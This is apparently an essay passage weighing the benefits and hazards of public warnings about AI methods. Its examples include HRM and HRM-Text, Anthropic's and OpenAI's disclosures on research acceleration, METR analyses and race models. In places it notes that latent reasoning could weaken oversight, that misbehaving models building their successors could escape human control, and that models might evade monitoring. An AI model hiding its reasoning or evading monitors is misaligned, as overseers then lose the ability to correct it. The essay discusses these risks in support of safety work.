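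ARC Prize then looked for the source of the performance. When its researchers replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about 5 percentage points of HRM's, without any tuning. HRM used more computation than the transformer, so even this small gap may overstate the benefit of the hierarchy. The outer loop mattered far more. A second pass raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled the single-pass score. Most of this benefit came from using the loop in training. A model trained with up to 16 passes beat one trained with a single pass by more than 15 points, even when both answered in one pass.

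Wang and colleagues had made a similar comparison in their own paper and found that HRM more than doubled a transformer's score. But they had added the hierarchy and the adaptive outer loop together, so their experiment could not show which one helped.

HRM's small size and 1,000 examples are less surprising given that it trained on the example pairs of the same tasks it was later tested on. This was legitimate, because any solver may look at those pairs and the answers stayed hidden. However, the network identifies each puzzle by a label learned in training, so it cannot attempt a new puzzle without further training. When ARC Prize trained it only on the 400 tasks in the evaluation set, it still reached 31 percent, which suggests that training on other tasks had taught it little that transferred.

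Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, counted 3,988 pairs of grids in the 960 training tasks. Rotation, recoloring and similar changes turned these into 3.6 million training sequences. The learned labels add 449 million parameters to the advertised 27 million, which makes the full count about 17 times the advertised one, although any one puzzle uses only a tiny part of the label parameters. The abstract of the HRM paper attributes the nearly perfect Sudoku results to 1,000 examples, but the experiment that shows such accuracy used a training set of 3.8 million puzzles.

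Later work on puzzles has mostly confirmed ARC Prize's conclusion about the hierarchy. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) retrained HRM and its successors under the same conditions. Repeated computation clearly helped on some problems, such as mazes, where HRM solved 71 percent and a network without repetition solved 8 percent. But separate fast and slow modules had no consistent advantage over a single module that did both jobs. Their own model, with half of HRM's 27 million parameters and no separate modules, scored 59.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 11.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3 and 4.2 percent for the retrained HRM. These scores can't be compared with the 32 and 2 percent ARC Prize reported, because ARC Prize used hidden tasks.

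### How the forecast turned out

After ARC Prize published its analysis, the warning's author considered the specific predictions less likely to come true, but stood by the concern about the line of research as a whole. ARC Prize's tests and the strong performance of OpenAI's new GPT-5 on tasks that require acting independently had made a very rapid rise of a new kind of AI seem less likely.

The forecast was wrong. No model had met its conditions by 1 February 2026, and Sapient did not release a language model based on HRM until May.

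One failed forecast is limited evidence against a forecaster, since events with a probability of 75 percent fail to happen a quarter of the time. If we treat the market's 9 percent as a forecast of the same event, the failure had a probability of 0.91 under the market's forecast and 0.25 under the author's. It therefore favors the market by a factor of only about 3.6. The ablations are better evidence that the author was overconfident, because they undermined the reasons for the forecast months before the deadline.

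### HRM-Text

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, applied the design to language. Their model has 1 billion parameters. Training took 46 hours on 16 graphics processors and cost about $1,500. The model scored 60.7 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The open models in the comparison had 1.4 to 7 billion parameters and scored 58.0 to 67.4 percent, apart from one much weaker model. HRM-Text used an estimated 96 to 432 times less training compute than the models that scored in that range.

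Wang and colleagues had to add techniques for stabilizing training before the design would work on language. They also removed the adaptive outer loop, which ARC Prize had found very important, while keeping the two modules it had found to matter little. The puzzle experiments are therefore weak evidence about HRM-Text, and its efficiency needs a separate explanation.

Two changes had nothing to do with the architecture. Language models usually learn to predict all the text they see, but HRM-Text trained only on questions or instructions with responses, and it learned to predict only the responses. Wang and colleagues also changed the masking, which determines what parts of the text the network can use at each point, so that the network could read the whole question in both directions before answering. They tried each combination with a 1-billion-parameter transformer and with HRM, using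 the same compute, and obtained these MMLU scores:

| Training method | Transformer | HRM |
|---|---|---|
| Predict all the text | 40.6 | 43.7 |
| Predict only the response | 47.7 | 50.6 |
| Predict only the response and read the question in both directions | 53.2 | 60.7 |

The new objective and masking raise the ordinary transformer's score from 40.6 to 53.2, and switching to the HRM architecture then raises it to 60.7. Measured in this order, 62 percent of the gain comes from the training method and 38 percent from the architecture. The split depends on the order because switching to HRM adds only about 3 points without the new masking, compared with 7.6 points with it. The architecture seems to work especially well with this masking, although each figure comes from a single training run.

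A larger transformer came closer to HRM-Text's score. Wang and colleagues trained one with 3 billion parameters on the same data, with about the same compute as HRM-Text, and it scored 56.7 percent. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, one of the open models in the comparison, scored 58.0 percent with roughly 150 times as much compute. A conventional network can therefore achieve most of the claimed reduction in compute if it has the same data and training method. The architecture itself adds about 4 points at equal compute, which is useful but much less dramatic.

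Models other than HRM can also be trained cheaply. *HobbyLM* (2026) describes a language model with 1 billion parameters that took about 304 processor-hours to train, compared with 736 for HRM-Text. Its training used newer processors, and the comparison covers only cost, not ability, but it shows that a hobbyist can now afford to train a model of this size.

### Where the training data came from

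Larger models wrote part of HRM-Text's training data. Wang and colleagues label several of their sources as synthetic, including rewritten Wikipedia articles and most of the mathematics. One source, OpenMathInstruct-2, contains solutions that Nvidia researchers generated with a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama. Two others contain output from reasoning models, from which the team removed the long passages of thinking. The estimate of 96 to 432 times less compute covers only the training of HRM-Text and excludes the compute the larger models used to generate this data.

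HRM-Text's efficiency therefore comes partly from earlier models. A small team can reach a given level of ability cheaply once others have paid for models that can write good training material. That could still spread existing abilities to more people, but it is weak evidence that the method could produce a model better than the best ones.

The forecast had excluded models distilled from larger ones. Training on text that larger models wrote is close to distillation, so it is doubtful whether HRM-Text would have qualified even if Sapient had released it in time. It would not have matched GPT-4, for which OpenAI reported 86.4 percent on MMLU in 2023. It also does not keep learning after training, and it handles at most 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, far from the unlimited context the author had expected.

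### Replications since May 2026

No outside team appears to have published a replication of the 60.7 percent score. Sapient Intelligence cites an independent verification from April 2026, before the paper came out. Such a check can confirm a finished model's scores, but it can't show that someone else could train an equally good model for $1,500.

Several groups have built on the work. Qian, Gong and colleagues (2026) came closest to replicating it in *LoopVL*. They trained their own language model with Sapient's open code and data recipe, added some data of their own, and extended the model to images. They then compared it with two conventional models about four times its size, which had the same amount of training data and used slightly more compute. The HRM-style model scored best on five of eight visual tests, and a larger model scored best on the other three. This is independent evidence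 that the architecture is competitive at equal compute, consistent with the modest advantage in Sapient's own experiments. *Closing the Loop* (2026) used the HRM-Text data to train other kinds of models, and *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) put HRM's loops into a small language model of a different design.

### What Sapient disclosed about risk

Neither of Sapient's two papers contains a statement of risk. For the original HRM, the developers could have answered that a program that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes endangers nobody. They studied how the network reasons by converting its internal states into draft answers. In mazes, it seemed to explore several paths at once and then drop the bad ones. The developers did not establish what procedure the network actually follows, and they did not mention that latent reasoning could make a more capable system harder to oversee.

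The omission is more striking in the HRM-Text paper because its main selling points are recognized ways for research to affect safety. Wang and colleagues write that training a language model from scratch is now within reach of small laboratories and "even individuals". They also removed the reasoning models' thinking from the training data so that HRM-Text would rely on internal computation instead of explicit steps. The model can still write out its steps when asked, so overseers keep some readable reasoning. But Wang and colleagues present both changes purely as advantages.

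Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B*, the model's page on the website Hugging Face, discloses a little more. It describes the model as a "pre-alignment" checkpoint, meaning Sapient has not trained it to behave as an assistant, and warns that its outputs may contain inaccuracies, biases or unsafe content. The warning covers only this model's outputs, not any risk from the method. The page also reports that outsiders raised the model's coding scores from low single digits to between 40 and 50 with a modest amount of extra training. It shows 123,036 downloads in a month, so Sapient cannot know what most users will add to the model.

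Sapient has a reasonable defense. Anyone can download stronger models for free, so HRM-Text itself gives a malicious user almost nothing new. The defense is less convincing for the method, since Wang and colleagues claim it can "radically" change how much performance developers get from a given amount of compute, and they invite others to develop it further. If the evidence is good enough to support that hope, the paper should also include a sentence on what could go wrong.

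### What is left of the broader concern

The author's specific forecast was wrong, but it is too early to dismiss the concern about the wider line of research. Puzzle solvers of this type have improved considerably since June 2025 while becoming smaller. They are still specialists, and Shakhvalieva and colleagues suggest that a language model could use them as tools for narrow problems. In language and vision, networks with repeated computation now perform about as well as conventional ones that use the same amount of compute. None of these systems has the continual learning that worried the author most, and HRM's successors have not brought it noticeably closer.

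Sapient Intelligence still speaks of closing the gap between language models and "true general intelligence", and its flagship product is now PRAXIST, a system for autonomous AI-led research and development. The largest version of HRM in the published language experiments has 1 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues leave larger ones to future work. The 4-point advantage at that size might grow or vanish with scale, and nobody has published an experiment that tests this.

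## What a public warning can achieve

A warning prevents harm only if somebody hears it and does something useful that they would otherwise have done later or not at all. The harm that a warning prevents, which is b in the decision rule, therefore depends on the audience.

### What each audience could do

Safety researchers benefit most from an early start. Suppose the five researchers write that their method moves reasoning out of readable text and might work at a much larger scale. People who build monitoring tools could train a copy of the small model, find out which tools fail on it and look for replacements while the model can only solve puzzles. Without the warning, they might not start until a large company sells a product that uses the method. A head start helps more with a method that weakens oversight than with one that makes existing models cheaper, because researchers can already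 study existing models.

Other developers can check the warning, and some could afford the scaling experiment that the five researchers can't. They can also coordinate, for example by agreeing on tests to run before anyone trains a large version. Private worry isn't enough for that, because a company that suspects a method is dangerous won't propose a limit if it believes the others see no problem. A public warning lets each company know that the others have read it too.

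Governments need time more than technical detail. Hiring experts, drafting a reporting rule and passing it can take years, so officials who first learn of a method from its effects will probably act too late. But they can do little with one sentence from an unknown team, so a warning helps governments mainly after other experts have had a chance to confirm it.

The argument for warning the public is partly about fairness. People who would suffer from an accident have a claim to know about the risk and to object, even if their objections change nothing. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, gave a similar reason for his company's warning about AI that builds AI. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), he said it was best to "basically give people a sense of what's coming". A paragraph in a technical paper hardly does this, since few of the people at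 risk will read it.

### What a warning adds to a published method

The five researchers will publish their method with or without a warning. A skilled builder can work out from the design, code and scores in their paper that the method may scale, and so would learn little from a warning that many more groups might soon build very capable systems. An official, or a safety researcher in another specialty, could not have inferred this from puzzle scores and may learn a great deal from the warning. The warning therefore adds little danger and may prevent much more harm than it causes.

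This reasoning counts only the harm that the warning itself adds. Take p = 0.02, b = 100 and c = 1 again, and suppose that if the method works, publishing it adds 60 units of harm and the warning adds another 5. A team that counts all 65 against the warning gets 0.02 × (100 − 65) = 0.7, which is less than c, and stays silent. The correct figure is 0.02 × (100 − 5) = 1.9, which is more than c. The 60 units are a reason to reconsider publishing the method, but not to leave out the warning.

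Daniel Kokotajlo, a coauthor of the AI 2027 scenario about rapid AI progress, makes a similar argument about large companies in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expects the Chinese government to use spying and hacking to learn what American companies are doing. He argues that a published safety case, which is a company's argument that a system is safe enough, would mostly contain information that foreign rivals already had or that would not help them go faster.

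The argument fails when a warning contains something that builders had missed. The developers of a maze solver might warn that it could plan routes for attack drones, an application no reader had considered. They might also reveal the next step in the research. HRM-Text owed much of its score to combining the HRM design with a different training objective and masking. Sapient published that combination nearly a year after the original HRM paper, and a 2025 warning that singled it out as dangerous would have shown competitors what to build. One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay objected that his proposals would speed up rivals by "pointing at the right research direction" and by helping them attract investment.

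A team can avoid much of this by describing the consequence it fears and leaving out the modification that might cause it. This makes the warning somewhat vague, and readers can't check it without knowing the reasons for it. The argument also assumes that builders will notice the paper anyway, which is true of famous results but not of most. It hardly applies when the evidence for the warning is secret, as it often is at large companies.

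### Anthropic's figures on AI-written code

In June 2026 Anthropic published some of its internal data to support a warning about recursive self-improvement. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by May its Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged, or accepted into its shared codebase. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (The introduction gives the baseline as 2021–2025, although output per engineer had already begun to climb in 2025.)

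The first figure measures who wrote the code, not who decided what to build. A line in a routine test counts as much as one that changes how a model learns. Anthropic considers the figure conservative, because its tracking misses some of Claude's code and the code not credited to Claude includes files that other software generated. The eightfold increase measures the quantity of code, and Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Neither figure measures how much faster the models are improving, which is what the warning is about.

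Other data in the post address that question more directly. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. To test Claude's research judgment, the company found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the AI's suggestion 64 percent of the time when it came from the best model of April 2026, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025.

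Those moments favored the AI, because Anthropic had picked ones where the human's choice left room for improvement. In 127 other moments, where the human's next move was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. This comparison appears in a footnote, but it matters for judging how close AI is to directing research by itself.

Anthropic warns that today's rare cases of misbehavior could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control. It gives no probability for this, though it considers a stall in progress unlikely. It also says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

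Outsiders could do more with the numbers than with the warning alone. Thomas Kwa works at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. In July, Kwa (2026) used the eightfold figure to estimate how much more research each person at Anthropic was producing. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, their code output has grown by a factor M and AI has sped up nothing else, then a standard economic model implies that their total output has grown by

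U = M^β.

With β = 0.5, this gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result depends little on how easily researchers can substitute coding for other work, and more on how wordy the code is. An earlier METR experiment suggests that people may write about 1.83 times as many lines when they use AI. Correcting for this reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and Kwa's estimate to about 2.

Research also needs computing power, which coding agents don't provide. Kwa cites a formula in which the pace of progress rises with researchers' output to the power of 0.55, so a 2.8-fold gain in output makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. An eightfold increase in code may therefore speed up progress by less than a factor of two. Kwa still finds the situation alarming, because computing power is also growing quickly. Others at METR disagree with the analysis, but they can now dispute particular assumptions.

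METR later studied the acceleration from inside Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. Rivals did not already have this evidence, so Anthropic had no reason to release it under the marginal argument.

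### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI made a similar tradeoff in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used *Perplexity and Intelligence* to publish measurements that the company had kept private. He acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, before developers train it for particular tasks. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen. If the model gave probability p₁ to the first token that actually came next, p₂ to the second and so on, its loss over N tokens is

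L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 percent, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 percent.

OpenAI released the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He warned that AI could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that research on alignment and monitoring would probably not keep up. He therefore proposed that developers agree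 on limits, based on loss and other measures, and not cross them until they can monitor their models well enough.

METR analyzed the data within days. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted each model's loss against its release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. They left out a model that OpenAI had not released. Loss declined by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint, in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

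The earlier decline was so small that a slight change in it would change the ratio a lot. If the decline had been 0.03 a year, the ratio would be only 5. METR now gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Two indexes that combine many capability tests show no matching break. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, and that using them better can raise test scores without changing the loss.

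Other readers looked for errors in the measurements. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change GPT-4o brought in 2024 to how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some earlier progress and exaggerated the contrast with 2026, but it would not explain the steep decline since February. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, worries that the whole curve's shape may be an artifact, and OpenAI concedes that its sample is small.

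Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. In Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026) points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses of 0.902 to 0.904 but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit based on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

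In his post, Pachocki also explains that AI is not yet responsible for most of the acceleration behind the sevenfold figure. He attributes it mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a smaller extent to automation, though AI has helped design the most recent models.

Published data can weaken a warning as well as support it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. These figures give reason for both concern and doubt, since the rate doubled in seven months but the agents still failed more often than not. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than influential forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.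 Naam used little data from Anthropic because it had not released comparably detailed figures.

### The case against developing AGI in secret

Kokotajlo writes about a later stage, when a company has AGI, an AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. In 2025 he guessed that companies usually announced a major new capability three to nine months after developing it. He expected them to keep AGI secret for longer, for fear of public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, while company leaders and some officials decided which of their concerns to take seriously.

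Kokotajlo calls this unsafe because some failures lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Once AI is more capable than people and has broad access to a company's computers, a single such failure could be catastrophic. A small group under pressure to succeed may convince itself that nothing is wrong. Even if the system behaved as intended, the group would have unprecedented power over everyone else, and he thinks even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse it.

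Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish their best internal test results and a safety case open to public comment, and that they let employees criticize it freely. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally, though he doesn't propose letting the public download them. He expects this to bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the safety analysis, but he is not confident in the particular policies.

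Kokotajlo used to think openness would intensify competition. He changed his mind because he came to believe rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. He compares the situation to the Manhattan Project, which kept the atomic bomb secret from the US Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

The comparison is weaker for rival companies, which may know less about one another than Soviet spies knew about the bomb. The commenter who raised the problem of research directions also made this point. Another commenter replied that transparency should apply to every company, so the question is whether the harm from a closer race reducing spending on safety would outweigh the benefit of wider scrutiny. That commenter thought investors and people in the industry already knew roughly what was happening, while everyone else lacked credible sources and could dismiss it as hype. This reply is more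 convincing for test results than for research plans, because a plan may help rivals catch up, while a score shows them how far ahead a company is.

Another objection is that publicity does not take power away from the people who choose an AI's goals. One commenter argued that if developers went public, the US president could take control of the project, and that nobody has a reliable way to combine the wishes of all humanity. Kokotajlo concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions, but his proposals would expose its reasoning to criticism and make an outright seizure of power harder to hide. Public pressure could even make matters worse. An otherwise sympathetic commenter estimated a 2 to 20 percent chance that it would reduce safety spending.

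Most of this does not apply to the five researchers, who have no AGI to hide and little power to abuse. But they too may judge their own work badly, and they can get outside criticism far more easily than a large company can.

### What warnings have changed

The clearest effect of these two posts was that two competitors shared data. Microsoft followed OpenAI by testing one of its own models on OpenAI's private sample, with permission, and reported a loss of 0.819. On December 4 Anthropic published its own loss curve, and Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind". He did not accept a limit based on loss alone and proposed combining several measures, including capability benchmarks, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies. The companies did not agree on a limit.

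Anthropic's June post drew attention to recursive self-improvement. The phrase "erupted on social media" afterwards, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The post's effect on research is harder to trace. METR's *Notes*, a dated list of its shorter studies, includes several from the following weeks on AI-driven acceleration, but METR had already published work on the subject in February and April. Only Kwa's analysis, which uses Anthropic's figure, clearly resulted from the post.

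METR's later study of Anthropic seems to have changed more minds. Mowshowitz says it led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, which he finds surprising because people inside the companies had been saying the same thing openly. If he is right, the outside assessment persuaded readers who had not been convinced by the companies' own warnings.

Evidence that warnings change what developers build is much weaker. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run remained on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. The pause came two months after Anthropic's post, but OpenAI may have been persuaded more by its own experience than by any warning. It attributed the pause to the growing risks of developing and testing models internally, and its own research data show that staff time on safety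 and alignment grew faster after it responded to a security incident in July.

In November Anthropic said it had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. In June it had offered only to slow down if others did. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses the announcement as marketing, and notes that outsiders never saw the original schedule and that Anthropic decides which work is exempt as safety research. Even if the delay is real, it is an example of a company acting on its own concerns rather than persuading others to act.

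Effects on governments are the hardest to establish. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that discussing perplexity could further the goals of the White House Accords, under which AI companies had agreed to set safety standards. His statement expresses a hope of influencing policy. Showing that a warning changed a rule would require evidence from the people who wrote the rule, because incidents, lobbying and news coverage also influence them.

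These examples also come from companies with large audiences and data that nobody else has. The forum post about HRM is a closer comparison for a small team with an unproven method. It called for safety researchers to move some of their work to new architectures. Counting the projects that began afterwards and recording why researchers started them would show whether the post had any effect, but nobody seems to have done this.

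## How a public warning can increase the danger

Companies building AI read warnings as well as safety researchers do. If the five researchers announce that their puzzle solver may contain a missing part of general intelligence, a company looking for ideas for its next model could treat the announcement as a tip. In the decision rule, this effect is part of *a*, the harm a warning adds by speeding others up.

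### From a warning to a bigger budget

An attention hazard works by changing people's priorities. Researchers publish thousands of machine learning papers a year, and even a rich laboratory can test only a few new methods at large scale, so its staff must guess which ones are worth the computing time. A public warning helps them guess, because people who fear a method usually think it is powerful. Someone at the laboratory may read the warning and propose an experiment. If it goes well, managers assign more people and processors to the method, competitors hear about it, and investors ask other companies about their own work in the area.

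A public warning does more harm if the laboratory would not have tried the method anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that early adoption by a large laboratory does 200 units of harm if the method works. If the paper is already famous, a warning might raise the chance of early adoption from 60 to 65 percent, which adds 10 units of expected harm. If the paper is obscure, the warning might raise the chance from 5 to 55 percent, which adds 100 units and would cancel a benefit of 100 units. Warnings about obscure methods are therefore the most hazardous, although safety researchers are also least likely to find those methods by themselves.

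The Tylenol poisonings are a clear example of this mechanism. People had long been able to poison the capsules, but poisonings began all at once when the idea received publicity, according to a summary of writing on information hazards by Nonlinear, a group that starts projects meant to benefit the long-term future. But a poisoner needs little beyond the idea, while an AI developer also needs a method that works, skilled staff and a budget.

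In a post on LessWrong, the forum that carried the HRM warning, one author asked people to stop publishing any ideas, insights or research about AI. The author argued that labeling an idea as dangerous does not help, because the label still shows readers which ideas are powerful. The author also rejected the defense that an idea is already public, because publishing it again can spread it further. In the author's view, people should publish only what helps those trying to make AI safe more than it helps those trying to make it powerful. Because the second group is much larger and richer, the author expected almost all AI research to fail this test. In the comments, the author made an exception for work on what goals an AI should have, and said the post was meant to make people weigh the decision to publish.

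Several commenters doubted that developers take ideas from strangers so readily. One wrote that developers have more ideas than they can pursue and don't know which are correct, so they ignore those without strong experimental evidence or the support of a respected researcher. On this view, a warning from an unknown five-person team would redirect very little money. This is a good objection, but it also limits what the warning can achieve, since safety researchers have too many ideas to choose from as well. A more credible team would probably raise both a and b.

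### Whether warnings helped create the leading laboratories

A broader claim is that talk of AI risk helped inspire the founding of the companies that now lead the field. The best evidence is testimony from Sam Altman, who wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Yudkowsky cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was one of the first people to warn about AGI. Altman said Yudkowsky had gotten many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Other facts fit this account. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, who became an early investor, through a 2010 conference that MIRI organized under its former name. Elon Musk had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI before he cofounded OpenAI.

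Altman knew firsthand why OpenAI began, but he was also needling a critic. His remark is good evidence that warnings influenced some founders and much weaker evidence that they brought AGI closer. Neural networks began winning major image recognition contests in 2012, and the commercial success that followed would have attracted investment without any warnings of extinction. The warnings may also have made these founders more careful than the people who would otherwise have led the field. And Yudkowsky spent many years writing and speaking about AGI in general, so we can learn little from this history about the effect of a single paragraph about one method.

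### What rivals learn about each other

Information can also increase danger by changing how rivals behave, even if nobody learns a new technique. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

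A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, differences in skill matter more than anything a team can gain by cutting corners.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which gives the runner-up an expected value of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first, which means that the leader can afford a safety level of at most

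s = Δ/e.

Suppose µ = 2 and e = 1, the teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.3, and both teams know this. The leader is ahead by only 0.2, so it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. If each team knew only its own capability, the same leader would choose 0.75 and run a 25 percent risk, because it would not know that its rival was so close. But if the rival's capability were 0.5 and both teams knew it, the leader could take every precaution and still win.

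Averaging over all possible capabilities, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Importance of skill (µ) and enmity (e) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 4, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

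The teams are safest when they don't even know their own capability, because a team that cuts corners may ruin a race it would have won anyway. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this state, since nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. When teams know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own, the danger is greater in the bottom two rows but smaller in the top one, where enmity is lower. So even this model does not imply that disclosure is always harmful.

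It also assumes that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, dropped that assumption for a race between two states. If k₁ and k₂ are the states' scores, the first state wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and m measures how decisive a lead is. With m = 1, a lead of 0.2 wins about 55 percent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. With m = 6 it wins 77 percent of the time, and with m = 20, 98 percent.

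In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close sacrifice safety to win. They show that the first effect is stronger unless small leads are very decisive. In the case they plot, knowing both capabilities becomes safer than knowing only one's own when m, which measures how decisive a lead is, falls below 6. Knowing neither capability is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own.

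Their historical examples suggest that openness can either calm a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had 4. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. More openness might have calmed both races. But the public launch of Sputnik showed the United States that it was narrowly behind, and it sped up its satellite program, while South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without provoking a race. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since the researchers chose them to fit, and a rapid missile buildup is not the same as careless engineering.

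The loss figures that OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic published in late 2026 show roughly where each company stands, which is the kind of information these models describe. A warning from the five researchers would show only that a certain route might work. For an unproven method, m is probably low because nobody knows how much extra effort would help, and when m is low, both states in the model take few risks. The danger is that a persuasive warning could reduce this uncertainty. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published freely. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government increased its spending enormously.

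Both models also assume that every team already knows how its precautions affect the chance of disaster. A warning is useful mainly to people who do not know this. If the warning convinces a team that skipping precautions is more dangerous than it had thought, the race could become safer in a way that neither model includes.

### When any one team can speak for all

Several teams may notice the same danger, and each can make it public without asking the others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when the members of a well-meaning group each act on their own judgment, one of them is too likely to take a harmful step.

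Suppose that ten teams have each found a method that they would do better not to discuss. Each judges independently and has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to disclose it. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so the chance that at least one of them discloses is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40 percent.

If 20 teams each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to disclose a risk, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one discloses it is 64 percent. The most optimistic team decides for everybody, because the others cannot take the information back. If the teams tended to make the same mistakes, the chance would be closer to 5 percent.

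Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone in such cases. If the ten teams agreed to disclose only when at least six were in favor, the chance of a wrong disclosure would fall to about three in a million. But such a rule can block good warnings. Suppose the world needs to hear about the method, and each team has a 30 percent chance of realizing this. The chance that somebody speaks is 97 percent if each team may act alone, but 5 percent if six must agree.

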